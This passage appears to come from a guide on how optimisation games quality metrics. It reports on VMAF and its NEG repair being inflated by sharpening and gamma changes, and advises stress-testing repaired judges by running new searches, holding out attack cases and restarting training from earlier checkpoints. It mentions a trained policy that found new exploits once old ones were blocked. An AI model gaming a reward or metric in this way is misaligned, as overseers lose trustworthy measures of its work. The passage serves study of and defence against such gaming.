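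The best adjustment raised VMAF by a median of 50.2 per cent and by as much as 218.8 per cent. For six of the videos, 114 people compared the altered versions with each other and with the originals. When they compared an altered version with its original, they preferred the original 58.3 per cent of the time, although the alterations had raised VMAF by 46 per cent on average. Viewers did rank one adjustment, which compressed the range of brightness, above the original.

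NEG held up much better, but a combination of sharpening and gamma correction, which changes the brightness of the mid-tones, still raised its score by 5.93 per cent on average and by up to 23.6 per cent. The gain was above 5 per cent in 15 of 22 videos. When Siniukov and colleagues tuned the same combination for the original VMAF, viewers rated the result the worst of all the versions. The videos tuned for NEG probably looked no better, but the team did not collect viewer ratings to confirm this.

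The formula suggests why some gain remains. NEG caps g at 1, so contrast beyond the original's doesn't raise the score. But compression normally pulls g below 1, and sharpening the video beforehand can raise it back towards 1 without reaching the cap.

Encoder developers also adapted to the repaired version. *Add tune=vmaf_neg mode*, a change to libaom by AOMedia, the industry group behind AV1, lets users optimise a video for NEG. AOMedia's log of later changes lists an improvement to how this mode chooses its processing settings. Developers also still tune for the original VMAF. In July 2026, AOMedia's *SVT-AV1 v4.2.0* (2026) gave another encoder a mode intended to cut the data needed for a given VMAF score by about 15 per cent. *Add and optimize TUNE-VMAF mode* explains that this mode never runs VMAF and sharpens every frame before compression. The developers could do this because they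 already knew that sharpening raises VMAF scores.

A month earlier, Netflix had released a new generation of the metric. According to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of Netflix's announcement, the caps on contrast are now on by default. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes a new sub-score for flaws that compression adds to a picture, such as visible blocks, because DLM mainly penalises lost detail. The new sub-score may make some exploits harder, but confirming this would require another attack on the metric.

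### Running the optimiser again

A repaired metric has to pass three tests. It should give low scores to the old exploits, it should still rank good outputs correctly, and a new search against it should fail to find new exploits. NEG did well on the first two in Li's memo. The remaining weakness appeared only when Siniukov and colleagues ran a new search. The runs with blocked patterns described earlier also support running a new search, since in two of them the policy soon found a different exploit.

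The new search should optimise at least as hard as the real optimiser will, and it should include methods that the old exploit did not need. A search confined to the contrast adjustment that worked best on VMAF might have missed the combination that worked on NEG. The new search should also cover enough inputs. If an attack on 20 inputs finds no exploit, the same attack could still succeed on up to 14 per cent of inputs, at 95 per cent confidence.

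The practitioner should keep some of the attack cases out of the repair. A judge adjusted until it rejects 15 known exploits may reject those 15 and little else, much as Wahi's code judge may have overfitted to its 15 repositories. The cases kept out give a fairer estimate of how well the repaired judge rejects new exploits. The practitioner also has to remeasure the usual gap between the metric and the control, because the repair has changed the metric's errors.

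It helps to start the search from both the original model and the model that learned the old exploit. Starting from the original model shows what an ordinary training run would find. The other model already produces many outputs like the old exploit, so starting from it quickly shows whether a small variation still scores well. For the same reason, real training should restart from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread.
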